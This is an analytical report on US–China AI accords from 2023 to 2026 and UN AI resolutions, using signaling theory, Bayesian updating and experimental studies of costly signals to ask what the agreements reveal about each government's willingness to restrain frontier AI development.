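# Costly and cheap signals in US–China AI agreements and UN resolutions

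## The accords and what they are asked to show

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and since late 2023 their governments have made a few commitments to each other about it. They agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In this report, "accord" means any of these pledges, agreements to talk or UN resolutions.

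None of the accords limits how either country develops AI. People who hope for such limits still look to the accords for clues about what each government would give up, because governments rarely reveal this before negotiations begin. People disagree about how good these clues are, and the answer depends on what each government would have done without the accords.

### Timeline

- 15 November 2023: at a summit in Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up government talks on AI, as China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).
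- 21 March 2024: the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which had China among its 123 co-sponsors by the count in Lederer's *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024).
- 14 May 2024: officials of the two governments met in Geneva to discuss AI risk and safety, in what the White House (2024) called a "candid and constructive discussion".
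- 1 July 2024: the General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution, with US support, on giving developing countries an equal chance to use and benefit from AI.
- 16 November 2024: in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed, in the words of the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The UN held further votes on AI in 2025 and 2026. Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden in January 2025, met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that a fourth meeting was likely in Miami in December.

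### Frontier restraint

Frontier restraint means that a country accepts limits on how fast or how far it develops the most capable AI systems. Its government might cap the computing power a company may use to train a single model, or forbid work on systems above some level of ability until they pass agreed safety tests. Companies build most of these systems in both countries, so each government would have to hold back its own firms. It would also give up any commercial and military advantage the next models would have brought.

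Much AI policy falls outside this definition. Export controls slow a rival's development but not one's own. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Rules about how people use AI also fall outside the definition, because a state can keep AI out of the nuclear launch decision while its laboratories train increasingly capable models.

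Calls for restraint in frontier AI development grew louder in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies asked for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). One of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argued that such regulation would need cooperation between the United States and China, but also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. The rhetoric cooled before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, but any deal would have to overcome each side's suspicion that talk of limits is a trick to let the other get ahead.

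### Two rankings of four outcomes

Suppose each government either restrains its frontier development or does not. Real limits come in degrees, but the simple case is enough to show the problem. Each government then faces four possible outcomes, and two rankings of them matter most.

| Outcome | What the government and its rival do | Restraint-preferring type | Lead-preferring type |
|---|---|---|---|
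| Mutual restraint | Both hold back | Best | Second |
| Leading alone | The government presses on, the rival holds back | Second | Best |
| Unrestrained race | Neither holds back | Third | Third |
| Restraining alone | The government holds back, the rival presses on | Worst | Worst |

A government's type is its private ranking of the outcomes, which others have to infer from its actions. The two types differ only in how they order the top two rows. Both dread restraining alone, and both prefer mutual restraint to an unrestrained race. A lead-preferring government can therefore sincerely praise mutual restraint as better than a race, even though it would rather have the lead.

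That one swap changes what the government will do once a deal is in place. The lead-preferring type does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, unless something outside the ranking, such as inspections and penalties, stops it. If the rival holds back, pressing on gets it the lead, which it likes best, and if the rival presses on, it avoids being the only one to hold back. When both sides have this ranking, game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

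A restraint-preferring government wants to hold back if its rival does and to press on if its rival does not, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. (When both sides have this ranking, the situation is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.) Suppose, for illustration, that the government values mutual restraint at 3, pressing on alone at 2, both sides pressing on at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and pressing on is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above one half.

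The threshold rises as the outcome of restraining alone gets worse. If that outcome is a disaster worth −4, restraint is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4, and *p* has to exceed five sixths. A government that fears falling permanently behind in a decisive technology may need to be very sure that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself.

Without enforcement, a lead-preferring rival never holds back, so *p* can be no higher than the probability that the rival is restraint-preferring. It may be a good deal lower, because a restraint-preferring rival is making the same calculation about the other government. Two governments that both like mutual restraint best can end up racing because each takes the other for a lead-preferring type. The types matter mainly because such a mistake can be enough to lose a deal that both sides wanted.

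The rival's type also affects what sort of deal to offer. With a restraint-preferring rival, the main task is reassurance, and fairly light arrangements might do, such as regular exchanges of information about what each side's laboratories are building. A deal is also possible with a lead-preferring rival, since it too would take mutual restraint over a race. But that deal would need inspection good enough to catch cheating early, and penalties heavy enough to make leading alone unattractive or impossible. A government that offers such a rival a deal resting on trust gives it the lead. If a government insists on intrusive inspection with a restraint-preferring rival, the talks may fail over access to laboratories and data centers when a lighter deal would have held.

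Dividing governments into two types is a simplification. A government that thought the dangers of advanced AI were imaginary might prefer even an open race to mutual restraint, in which case no deal, however designed, would attract it. Ministries within a government may also rank the outcomes differently, and the ranking can change with a new president, a frightening accident or a shift in who is ahead. "Type" here means the ranking that would determine how the state acted if it received a real offer.

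### Readouts

Most of what outsiders know about these leaders' meetings comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes. Officials usually write them within hours and choose what goes in. The two leaders issued no joint statement at Woodside, as Good Morning America noted, so there was no agreed text to check the two readouts against.

Two honest readouts of the same meeting can differ a good deal. Each government writes for its own public, allies and officials, gives the most space to its own leader's points, and leaves out what would embarrass it or look like a concession. After the Woodside meeting, China's Foreign Ministry published Xi's warning to Biden to stop arming Taiwan. The White House reported Biden's assurance that US policy on Taiwan had not changed and his call for Chinese military restraint around the island (*Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with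 President Xi Jinping*, 2023).

The two governments also described the AI agreement differently. The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. Xinhua reported only that they had agreed to establish talks on AI. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, judged the Chinese statement vaguer because it listed AI alongside counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation. The difference is small, but "advanced" is the word that matters most for frontier restraint. It is the only hint in the Woodside announcement that the talks might cover frontier systems, and it came from the American side.

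After the Washington summit of September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, which Trump prefers. The Chinese State Council confirmed the arrangements in almost the same sentences, but called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com quoted both versions). The timing also differed slightly, with the next exchange due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Someone who read only the White House version would have thought Beijing had adopted a term that its own announcement did not use.

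A subject's absence from a readout is weak evidence that nobody raised it, because both governments omit subjects selectively. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI, trade and oil shipments in Shenzhen. Beijing's readout left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, AsiaOne reported. The White House fact sheet on the May 2026 summit did not mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*, although it had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks.

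The safest evidence is a commitment that both governments publish separately in their own names. The Lima pledge qualifies because both the White House and Xinhua reported it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added the explanation that humans "instead of AI" should keep control. When only one government reports a commitment, its readout is good evidence of what that government wanted people to hear, but weaker evidence of what the other accepted.

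### What it means that the accords are not binding

None of the accords creates duties under international law, as a treaty would. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the other parties may demand redress or, if the breach is serious enough, suspend their own obligations. Biden and Xi's affirmations at Woodside and Lima were political statements. Biden did not need the Senate's consent for them, as the US Constitution requires for a treaty, and a successor could drop them without any legal procedure. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like AI, and Lederer describes both 2024 resolutions as "non-binding". The Assembly adopted them by consensus, meaning no state objected and so no recorded vote took place.

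Concern for its reputation is the main remaining incentive for a government to keep its word. That incentive works only if others can detect a breach, and none of the accords provides for inspectors.

However, a promise can be useful evidence even if it isn't legally binding. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. They signed no treaty and the promises had no legal force, but keeping them still meant giving up weapons that both militaries had paid for and planned around. The value of the AI accords as evidence therefore depends much more on what a government has to give up to keep them than on whether they are binding.

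### The question for an observer

In October 2023, an analyst might have put the chance that China's government was restraint-preferring at 30 percent. Over the next thirteen months, the analyst would have seen the meetings in Woodside, Geneva and Lima and two UN resolutions. Should the estimate stay at 30 percent, or rise to 35 or 60? How, if at all, should the analyst's separate estimate for the United States change? The answers depend largely on whether a lead-preferring government would have done the same things, which is the central idea of signaling theory.

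The figures for the two countries can change independently. All five events on the list took place under Biden, while Xi led China throughout and still does. The 2023 and 2024 accords are therefore more direct evidence about China's current government than about the current US government, for which the Trump administration's conduct is stronger evidence.

Later statements do not settle whether either country prefers restraint or a lead in AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). That could mean a limit on development or only a rule about use. In an article about Trump's agreement to hold a dialogue with China on AI risks, Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) recalled Trump's view that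 beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. A president who prefers a lead could hold that view and still want the dialogue. It is harder to say whether a president who prefers restraint would talk that way in public, perhaps to keep a strong bargaining position.

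## What makes an act informative about preferences

Trump's talk of beating China is weak evidence of his type if a president of either type might talk that way. The same is true of a vote or a signature. Since about 1970, scholars have studied what makes some acts more revealing than others.

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He used the word "signal" for a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a public promise. A deceptive government can send a signal as easily as an honest one can. An "index" is a statement or act that observers believe a deceiver would find hard to fake, because it is closely tied to what the government wants or can do. An intercepted message between two ministers is an index as long as the ministers don't know that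 anyone is listening. Once they find out, they can plant false messages, so an intercept is no longer an index.

Later writers mostly call both kinds of act signals and sort them by cost. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody, although it can convey information in models where speaker and listener want similar things. A costly signal is an act whose cost makes it worthwhile for one type of government but not another.

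### Costs that differ between types

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how costs can make a signal believable. In its example, a worker produces either 1 or 2 units of value, and employers cannot tell which before hiring. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker only 0.5, because more productive workers find studying easier. The example assumes that education adds nothing to what a worker produces, so employers care about it only as evidence of productivity.

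Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. If that much education costs a more productive worker 0.75 and a less productive worker 1.5, the more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, which is better than the 1 she would get otherwise. The less productive worker would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he doesn't study. Employers can therefore identify the more productive workers by their education.

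If employers raised the requirement to 1.9 units, the diploma would cost productive workers more, but employers would learn nothing new from it. If education cost every worker the same, it would stop working as a signal. At the original requirement, everyone would study if the cost were 0.5 per unit, and nobody would if it were 1. In both cases the types would be pooling, which means they would all act alike and employers couldn't tell them apart by what they did. In Spence's example the types are separating, which means they act differently and employers can infer each worker's type from the act.

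Agreements work the same way. Suppose signing one is worth 2 to either type of government, because it brings goodwill abroad and calmer relations with the other side.

| Accord | Cost to restraint-preferring type | Cost to lead-preferring type | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |
| Expensive for everyone | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both |
| Too expensive for everyone | 3 | 3 | Neither |
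| Inspections | 1 | 3 | Only the restraint-preferring type |

Inspections are a greater burden on the lead-preferring type because they interfere with its plans. Any government that accepts inspections gives up some secrecy and puts up with the inspectors' visits, but one that means to press on rather than hold back also loses the chance to build a lead unseen.

An act separates the two types when the restraint-preferring type gains by it on balance and the lead-preferring type loses. The size of the sacrifice matters only because it has to be large enough to deter the lead-preferring type. People often treat a large sacrifice as proof of sincerity, but both types would sign the accord that required each to sacrifice 1.5, so signing it would not show which type the signer is.

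The net gain from an act has to differ between types of government, and the difference can come from the benefit as well as the cost. If an accord were worth 4 to a government that prefers restraint and 2 to one that prefers a lead, a cost of 3 to each would be enough to separate them.

The benefit can also rise for both types, which makes them harder to separate. If the rival also restrained itself, an accord would be worth more to both types than goodwill alone, because even the lead-preferring type ranks mutual restraint above a race. If the accord's value to the lead-preferring type rose to 4, that type would accept inspections at a cost of 3. The deal might work very well, but observers could no longer tell a government's type from its decision to sign.

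### How far an act should move an estimate

In practice, an observer can only judge which preferences are more probable, because governments with different preferences can act the same way. A government that prefers restraint might refuse inspections because its generals object, and one that prefers a lead might accept them because it expects to fool the inspectors.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the government is restraint-preferring, divided by its probability if the government is lead-preferring. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds:

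odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst in October 2023 gave China's government a 30 percent chance of being restraint-preferring, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If a restraint-preferring government would sign an easy accord with probability 0.95 and a lead-preferring one with probability 0.90, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A signature therefore raises the odds to about 0.45, a probability of about 31 percent.

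Suppose a restraint-preferring government would take a harder step with probability 0.40 and a lead-preferring one with probability 0.05. The ratio is 8, and the estimate rises to about 77 percent. Taking the step is informative even though a restraint-preferring government would probably decline, because a lead-preferring one would be much less likely to take it.

| What the government does | Probability if restraint-preferring | Probability if lead-preferring | Likelihood ratio | New estimate (from 30%) |
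|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the easy accord | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| Refuses the easy accord | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Takes the hard step | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 77% |
| Declines the hard step | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 21% |

These probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic, but they illustrate that refusing an easy accord can be much more informative than signing it. Nearly every government signs, so a signature barely changes the analyst's estimate. Refusals are rare, but in this example the lead-preferring type is twice as likely to refuse, so one refusal would cut the estimate to 18 percent.

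The 0.90 matters most here. An analyst who thought a lead-preferring government would sign the easy accord only 60 percent of the time would move from 30 to 40 percent on seeing a signature. Two people can agree about everything a government did and still disagree about what it shows, because they disagree about what the other type of government would have done, which nobody can observe directly.

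Several weak signals can add up. Five easy accords, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise the analyst's estimate from 30 to about 36 percent. But that calculation treats each accord as independent evidence. If a government signed all five for the same reason, such as its leader wanting a quieter year with the other side, the analyst learns most from the first signature and should give the later ones less weight.

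### Tying hands and sinking costs

International relations scholars have mostly applied this reasoning to threats. A government that would fight over a territory wants its rival to know that, but its threat is hard to believe because a government that would not fight has reason to make the same one. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can make its commitments believable by tying its own hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject.

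Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make a threat costly. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. Fearon called this punishment "audience costs", and leaders incur them only if they back down. Leaders can also sink costs by paying up front for something like mobilizing troops, and they can't recover that money whatever happens next.

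In Fearon's model, a defender chooses how large a signal to send, a challenger decides whether to press its claim, and the defender then fights or gives way. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, defenders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, though this carries a higher risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the absence of bluffing is puzzling, since real leaders sometimes bluff.

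Tying hands also has the advantage of costing an honest government nothing, because a leader who intends to carry out a threat will never incur the penalty for abandoning it. Sunk costs fall on honest and dishonest governments alike, and they work as signals only because a bluffer gets less in return. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states the general principle that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not cost the actual sender anything. An accord that a restraint-preferring government would find painless could therefore be excellent evidence of that preference, if a lead-preferring government would find it painful.

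Yoder uses an argument from Fearon to explain why a limited commitment can look like weakness. When leaders who really mean to fight lose nothing by tying their hands, they have no reason to hold back and should stake as much reputation as possible. A smaller commitment can therefore suggest that a leader doesn't mean to fight.

Tying a government's hands can also change what it does, which is different from revealing what it wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the distinction between commitment and signaling, which scholars had often confused. Heavy penalties for cheating might make a government that prefers a lead keep its word without making it want restraint any more than before. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants the laboratories to slow down, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the government would do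 once the penalties lapsed.

### Quek's four mechanisms

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two features can vary separately, so there should be four mechanisms, and added reducible costs and installment costs to Fearon's pair. Tied-hands costs appear in the last row below as contingent costs.

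| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of following through | Everyday example | Diplomatic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Up front | None | Paying a non-refundable exam fee | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Reducible costs | Up front | Offsets some or all of the cost | Packing your bags after a quarrel | Evacuating military families before a possible war |
| Installment costs | Later, in any case | None | Signing a two-year gym contract | Maintaining the base year after year |
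| Contingent costs (tied hands) | Later, only after backing down | Avoids the cost | Telling all your friends that you will quit smoking | Publicly vowing to defend a territory |

Reducible costs, the least familiar of these, are incurred up front but offset later if the person follows through. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable with packed bags, because packing makes leaving easier and is a waste of time if they stay. Quek also gives the example of undergraduates who take graduate courses early to show that they are serious about a doctorate. The work is useful to them if they go on to the degree.

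Governments can recover such costs in several ways. A government that buys weapons before a war won't have to buy them during it. Bomb shelters make a war less terrible for the side that has them, even if they may do nothing to win battles. A government that raises taxes for defense may be unpopular at first and then look far-sighted if war comes. In each case the preparation makes war less of a burden for the government that made it, even if that government's chance of winning stays the same.

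This helps with a puzzle that Jervis noticed in 1970. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for more troops, started a civil defense program and planned fallout shelters. Jervis observed that such steps were cheap and did not appreciably improve the US military position, so it was hard to see why Moscow should take them seriously. Quek answers that their costs were partly reducible, because shelters would have some value to a president who expected to fight but none to one who was bluffing.

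The Cuban missile crisis the next year combined several mechanisms. Kennedy's naval blockade had to be paid for as long as it lasted, and he warned Americans of "many months of sacrifice". The blockade therefore carried installment costs, and abandoning it would also have hurt Kennedy politically. Kennedy also evacuated the families of US personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced casualties in a war. Soviet military intelligence then picked up an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek counts the report of this order among the key reports that reached the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev just before he wrote a letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

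Most real signals combine sunk costs with costs paid in installments. For a foreign nuclear base, the construction cost is sunk once the base is built, while the running cost is paid over time. By Quek's rough estimate, keeping 20 warheads at one NATO base costs about $260 million a year. The running cost may be large, but at the time of the announcement it is only a prediction. The government or a successor can stop paying, so observers have reason to give promised spending less weight than money already spent.

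### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

A government offering restraint in frontier AI wants to look trustworthy, rather than determined as it would in a crisis. Yoder calls this reassurance. The government receiving the offer is unsure whether the sender prefers restraint or a lead. When such distrust pushes two states with compatible aims into conflict, scholars call it a security dilemma.

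Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than signaling resolve, partly because of shifts in power. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is still weak, because revealing those aims early would provoke stronger states into blocking its rise. A rising state with friendly aims also cooperates, so cooperation doesn't show which kind of state it is. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found it so hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with many US-led institutions, but it would have had reason to do so whatever its long-term aims. In AI, the argument applies to whichever government expects its position to improve if the other side relaxes.

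Reassuring acts also tend to hurt honest senders. A state that cuts its forces to show good faith becomes weaker against every country, not only the one it wants to reassure. According to Yoder, an arms control agreement has to favor the receiver to be convincing, since a hostile state would also sign one that improved its own relative position. But an agreement that favors the receiver leaves the sender exposed, so even a friendly state may refuse it.

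This makes inaction hard to interpret. Suppose the only convincing step has a benefit of 2 but would cost a government that prefers restraint 3 and one that prefers a lead 5. Neither will take it, so an observer who treats inaction as proof of bad intentions will be wrong about the government that prefers restraint. In the earlier example, the hard step was within reach for some governments, but declining it still lowered the estimate only from 30 to 21 percent.

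Tying hands would avoid this problem, but Yoder finds few pure examples of it in reassurance. Audience costs arise only when the audience minds that its leader broke a promise. Publics care about their country's reputation for toughness, so they are less likely to punish a leader for dropping a concession to a rival than for backing away from a threat. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs for assurances were weaker than for threats, or did not appear at all. A president who promised Beijing to slow American AI development and then changed course might face little punishment at home.

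How informative a cooperative act is also depends on the issue it concerns. A government may give way on something it hardly cares about and hope that others see a general willingness to cooperate. Yoder argues that states in a territorial dispute have a reason to be honest about which issues matter most to them, since they want concessions on those. A state trying to reassure another has the opposite incentive if their goals conflict. It gains by making cooperation on minor issues look significant and uncooperative behavior look minor.

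Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. The argument depends partly on which signals scholars happen to have identified, and Yoder says that how often each kind actually occurs is an empirical question. Much of the argument would not apply to an arrangement that penalized only cheating and did not expose the honest party to anyone else.

### How people read costly signals

Signaling theory assumes that receivers work out what each type of sender would do and revise their beliefs accordingly. Experiments partly support this assumption, with large exceptions.

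Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Every participant read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek assigned each person at random to one mechanism and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

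| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made sunk-cost and tied-hands threats more believable than free ones, but low costs did not. Both were rated slightly less believable at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the difference could be due to chance. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal suggests a lack of resolve. Installment costs were the least effective, and even at 10 they did not make threats reliably more believable than free ones. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels.

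The result for reducible costs deserves some caution. At a cost of 0, all four groups were judging the same costless threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed ratings by more than a high sunk cost did. A low-cost reducible signal scored above its own unusually low baseline, but still below a costless threat described in tied-hands terms. Comparisons within each row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows.

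The experiments also mostly varied the size of the cost. Participants in the sunk-cost group learned what cost X had incurred but had to guess whether X would also have incurred it if bluffing. The results are therefore good evidence that people respond to large costs, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reason the theory gives.

An earlier study, Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (2016), found that senders understood the logic of costly signals but overestimated how well receivers understood it. Participants played signaling games for real stakes, and Quek randomly assigned some senders high resolve. Those senders were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to yield to a threat with a sunk cost than to one without. Threats without a sunk cost deterred 51 percent of the receivers who got one in the online version and 56 percent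 in a laboratory version at MIT.

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and compared their responses with the public's. Both tied hands and sunk costs made leaders and ordinary people judge a country more resolved. The leaders varied a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this variation, while their military and political experience did not.

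Leaders also rarely judge a rival alone. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and three co-authors ran a large experiment in which some people assessed an adversary's resolve individually and others did so in groups. The groups started with higher estimates of the adversary's resolve and revised them less in response to new information. If cabinets behave the same way, a costly signal will change their view of a rival less than it would change the view of a leader judging alone.

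These experiments all dealt with resolve. The closest test of reassurance is *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019), which used two survey experiments on the American public to test whether people would trust Iran more when it accepted costly terms in the 2015 deal limiting its nuclear program. Those who had needed the least reassurance to begin with revised their beliefs the most. Suspicious participants discounted the same information, so the costly signal pushed opinions further apart.

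Under Bayes' rule, two people who disagree about how often a deceiver would accept costly terms can assign different likelihood ratios to the same act and both be consistent. But a suspicious observer may set the ratio after the fact, deciding that whatever the rival just did is what a deceiver would do. No act could then change the observer's mind. Observers can partly guard against this by writing down, before the rival acts, how likely a deceiver and a sincere rival would each be to take that action.

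Trying to see things from the rival's side is not a reliable remedy for the security dilemma. In parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them toward escalation.

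## Agreeing to hold talks: from Woodside in 2023 to the 2026 dialogue

The first agreement, which Biden and Xi reached at Woodside in November 2023, was only to hold talks on AI. They announced no date, agenda or delegations. Only the American readout stated a purpose for the talks, which was to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety.

The leaders also agreed to cooperate against narcotics, with visible concessions from both sides. China agreed to act against companies making the ingredients of fentanyl, and within days the US Commerce Department lifted trade restrictions on a forensic institute run by China's Ministry of Public Security, as Beijing had wanted. By contrast, neither government is known to have given up anything to get the AI talks.

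### Geneva, May 2024

Six months passed before officials met, for a single day in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the bodies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

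Before the meeting, US officials told reporters to expect no joint results and ruled out any discussion of working together on frontier research. They also said they would not negotiate over measures protecting American technology, which include the export controls on advanced chips. Those controls were Beijing's main grievance about AI, but it still went ahead with the meeting.

China still attended, and its Foreign Ministry reported afterwards that the delegation had stated a "stern position" on American restrictions against China in AI. The ministry also called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The White House wrote that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised misuse of AI, "including by" China. Both governments called the discussion constructive, and neither mentioned any limit on AI development.

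Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors on the day of the meeting. The talks still went ahead, so both governments evidently saw some use in them, though their reasons may have had nothing to do with restraint.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, discussed a second round with Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing that August. Neither government reported one before Biden left office in January 2025.

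### Why either type would agree to talk

A government gives up very little by agreeing to talk. Preparation and travel take its officials perhaps a week. Domestic critics may complain, more so in Washington than in Beijing, where the Communist Party controls the press. American opponents can say that talks make a rival look respectable or give it useful information. A president can weaken that criticism by ruling out the sensitive subjects beforehand, as Biden's officials did.

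Disclosure looks like the most serious cost, but a government incurs it during the talks, through what its officials tell the other side, rather than by agreeing to meet. They can accept the invitation and then read out only prepared statements.

Against these costs stand several benefits, and a government of either type can enjoy nearly all of them.

| Benefit of talks | To a restraint-preferring government | To a lead-preferring government |
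|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rival | Finds out whether a deal would be safe | Finds out how close the rival is behind, or how far ahead |
| Looking responsible | Builds support for a deal | Weakens calls for real limits |
| Gaining time | Keeps a deal possible while experts work on inspection | Puts off pressure while its laboratories press on |
| Raising other grievances | Can complain about tariffs, chip controls or misuse | The same |

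The payoffs used earlier for a restraint-preferring government (3 for mutual restraint, 2 for leading alone, 1 for an open race and 0 for restraining alone) illustrate how large the first benefit could be. If that government gives its rival a 30 percent chance of holding back, it does better to press on, averaging 1.3. If talks revealed for certain what the rival would do, the government would hold back in the 30 percent of cases where the rival does and press on in the rest, averaging 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

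Certainty would therefore be worth 0.3 to it. A meeting in Geneva can't provide certainty, but even a one-in-ten chance of finding out would be worth 0.03, which may well be enough to justify going.

A lead-preferring government swaps the top two values and plans to press on whatever the rival does, so that knowledge is of no use to it. But it gains 2 whenever a rival that would have raced holds back instead, so it benefits if friendly talks make the rival a little less wary. Talks that raised the rival's chance of holding back from 30 to 32 percent would be worth 0.04 to it. These amounts are invented, and with other numbers the restraint-preferring type would gain more. In either case both types agree to talks, because the restraint-preferring type wants to learn whether it can trust the rival and the lead-preferring type wants the rival to trust it.

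An observer should therefore barely change their estimate of a government's type when it agrees to talks. If agreeing to talk is like the easy accord in the earlier example, the estimate would rise only from 30 to 31 percent.

In that example a refusal was more informative and cut the estimate to 18 percent. For talks between Washington and Beijing, that cut is probably too large. China broke off military and climate talks with the United States in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. If a government of either type would walk out over Taiwan, a walkout is evidence about that dispute, and the analyst's estimate for AI should barely change.

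### What the meetings themselves can show

The discussions themselves are a separate source of evidence. One delegation can ask how the other government would decide that a model was too dangerous to release, and whether anyone has the power to stop a company from releasing it. A vague answer may mean that the officials are hiding something or that their government has not decided. A detailed answer that outside evidence supports is harder to dismiss. An observer who knows only that the meeting took place does not hear these answers, which is one reason the governments may learn much more from talks than the public does.

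Outsiders can still look at who attends. Senior people have little time to spare, so their presence suggests that a government gives AI some priority, although it may only want good relations in general. Sending experts who test AI models is a better sign that a government intends to discuss details. But these experts are also best able to judge how advanced the other side is, so a government that wants a lead in AI has its own reason to send them.

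The agenda probably reveals more about a government's intentions than the list of attendees does. A government hoping for a mutual slowdown and one counting on a secret lead can both discuss the benefits of AI or the importance of human control without giving anything up. But the second has more to lose from an agenda item such as sharing the results of safety tests on unreleased models, because those results would show how capable the models are.

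Whether meetings continue is also evidence. Each further round takes time and political effort, an example of what Quek calls installment costs, and the benefits of merely appearing cooperative may fade if round after round produces nothing. Suppose that a restraint-preferring government that has attended every round so far would attend the next with probability 0.9, and a lead-preferring one with probability 0.75. Each round then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and five in a row would raise the analyst's estimate from 30 to about 52 percent, a much larger change than the initial agreement could justify. This result depends entirely on the lead-preferring government losing interest faster, which may never happen if the talks stay pleasant and empty.

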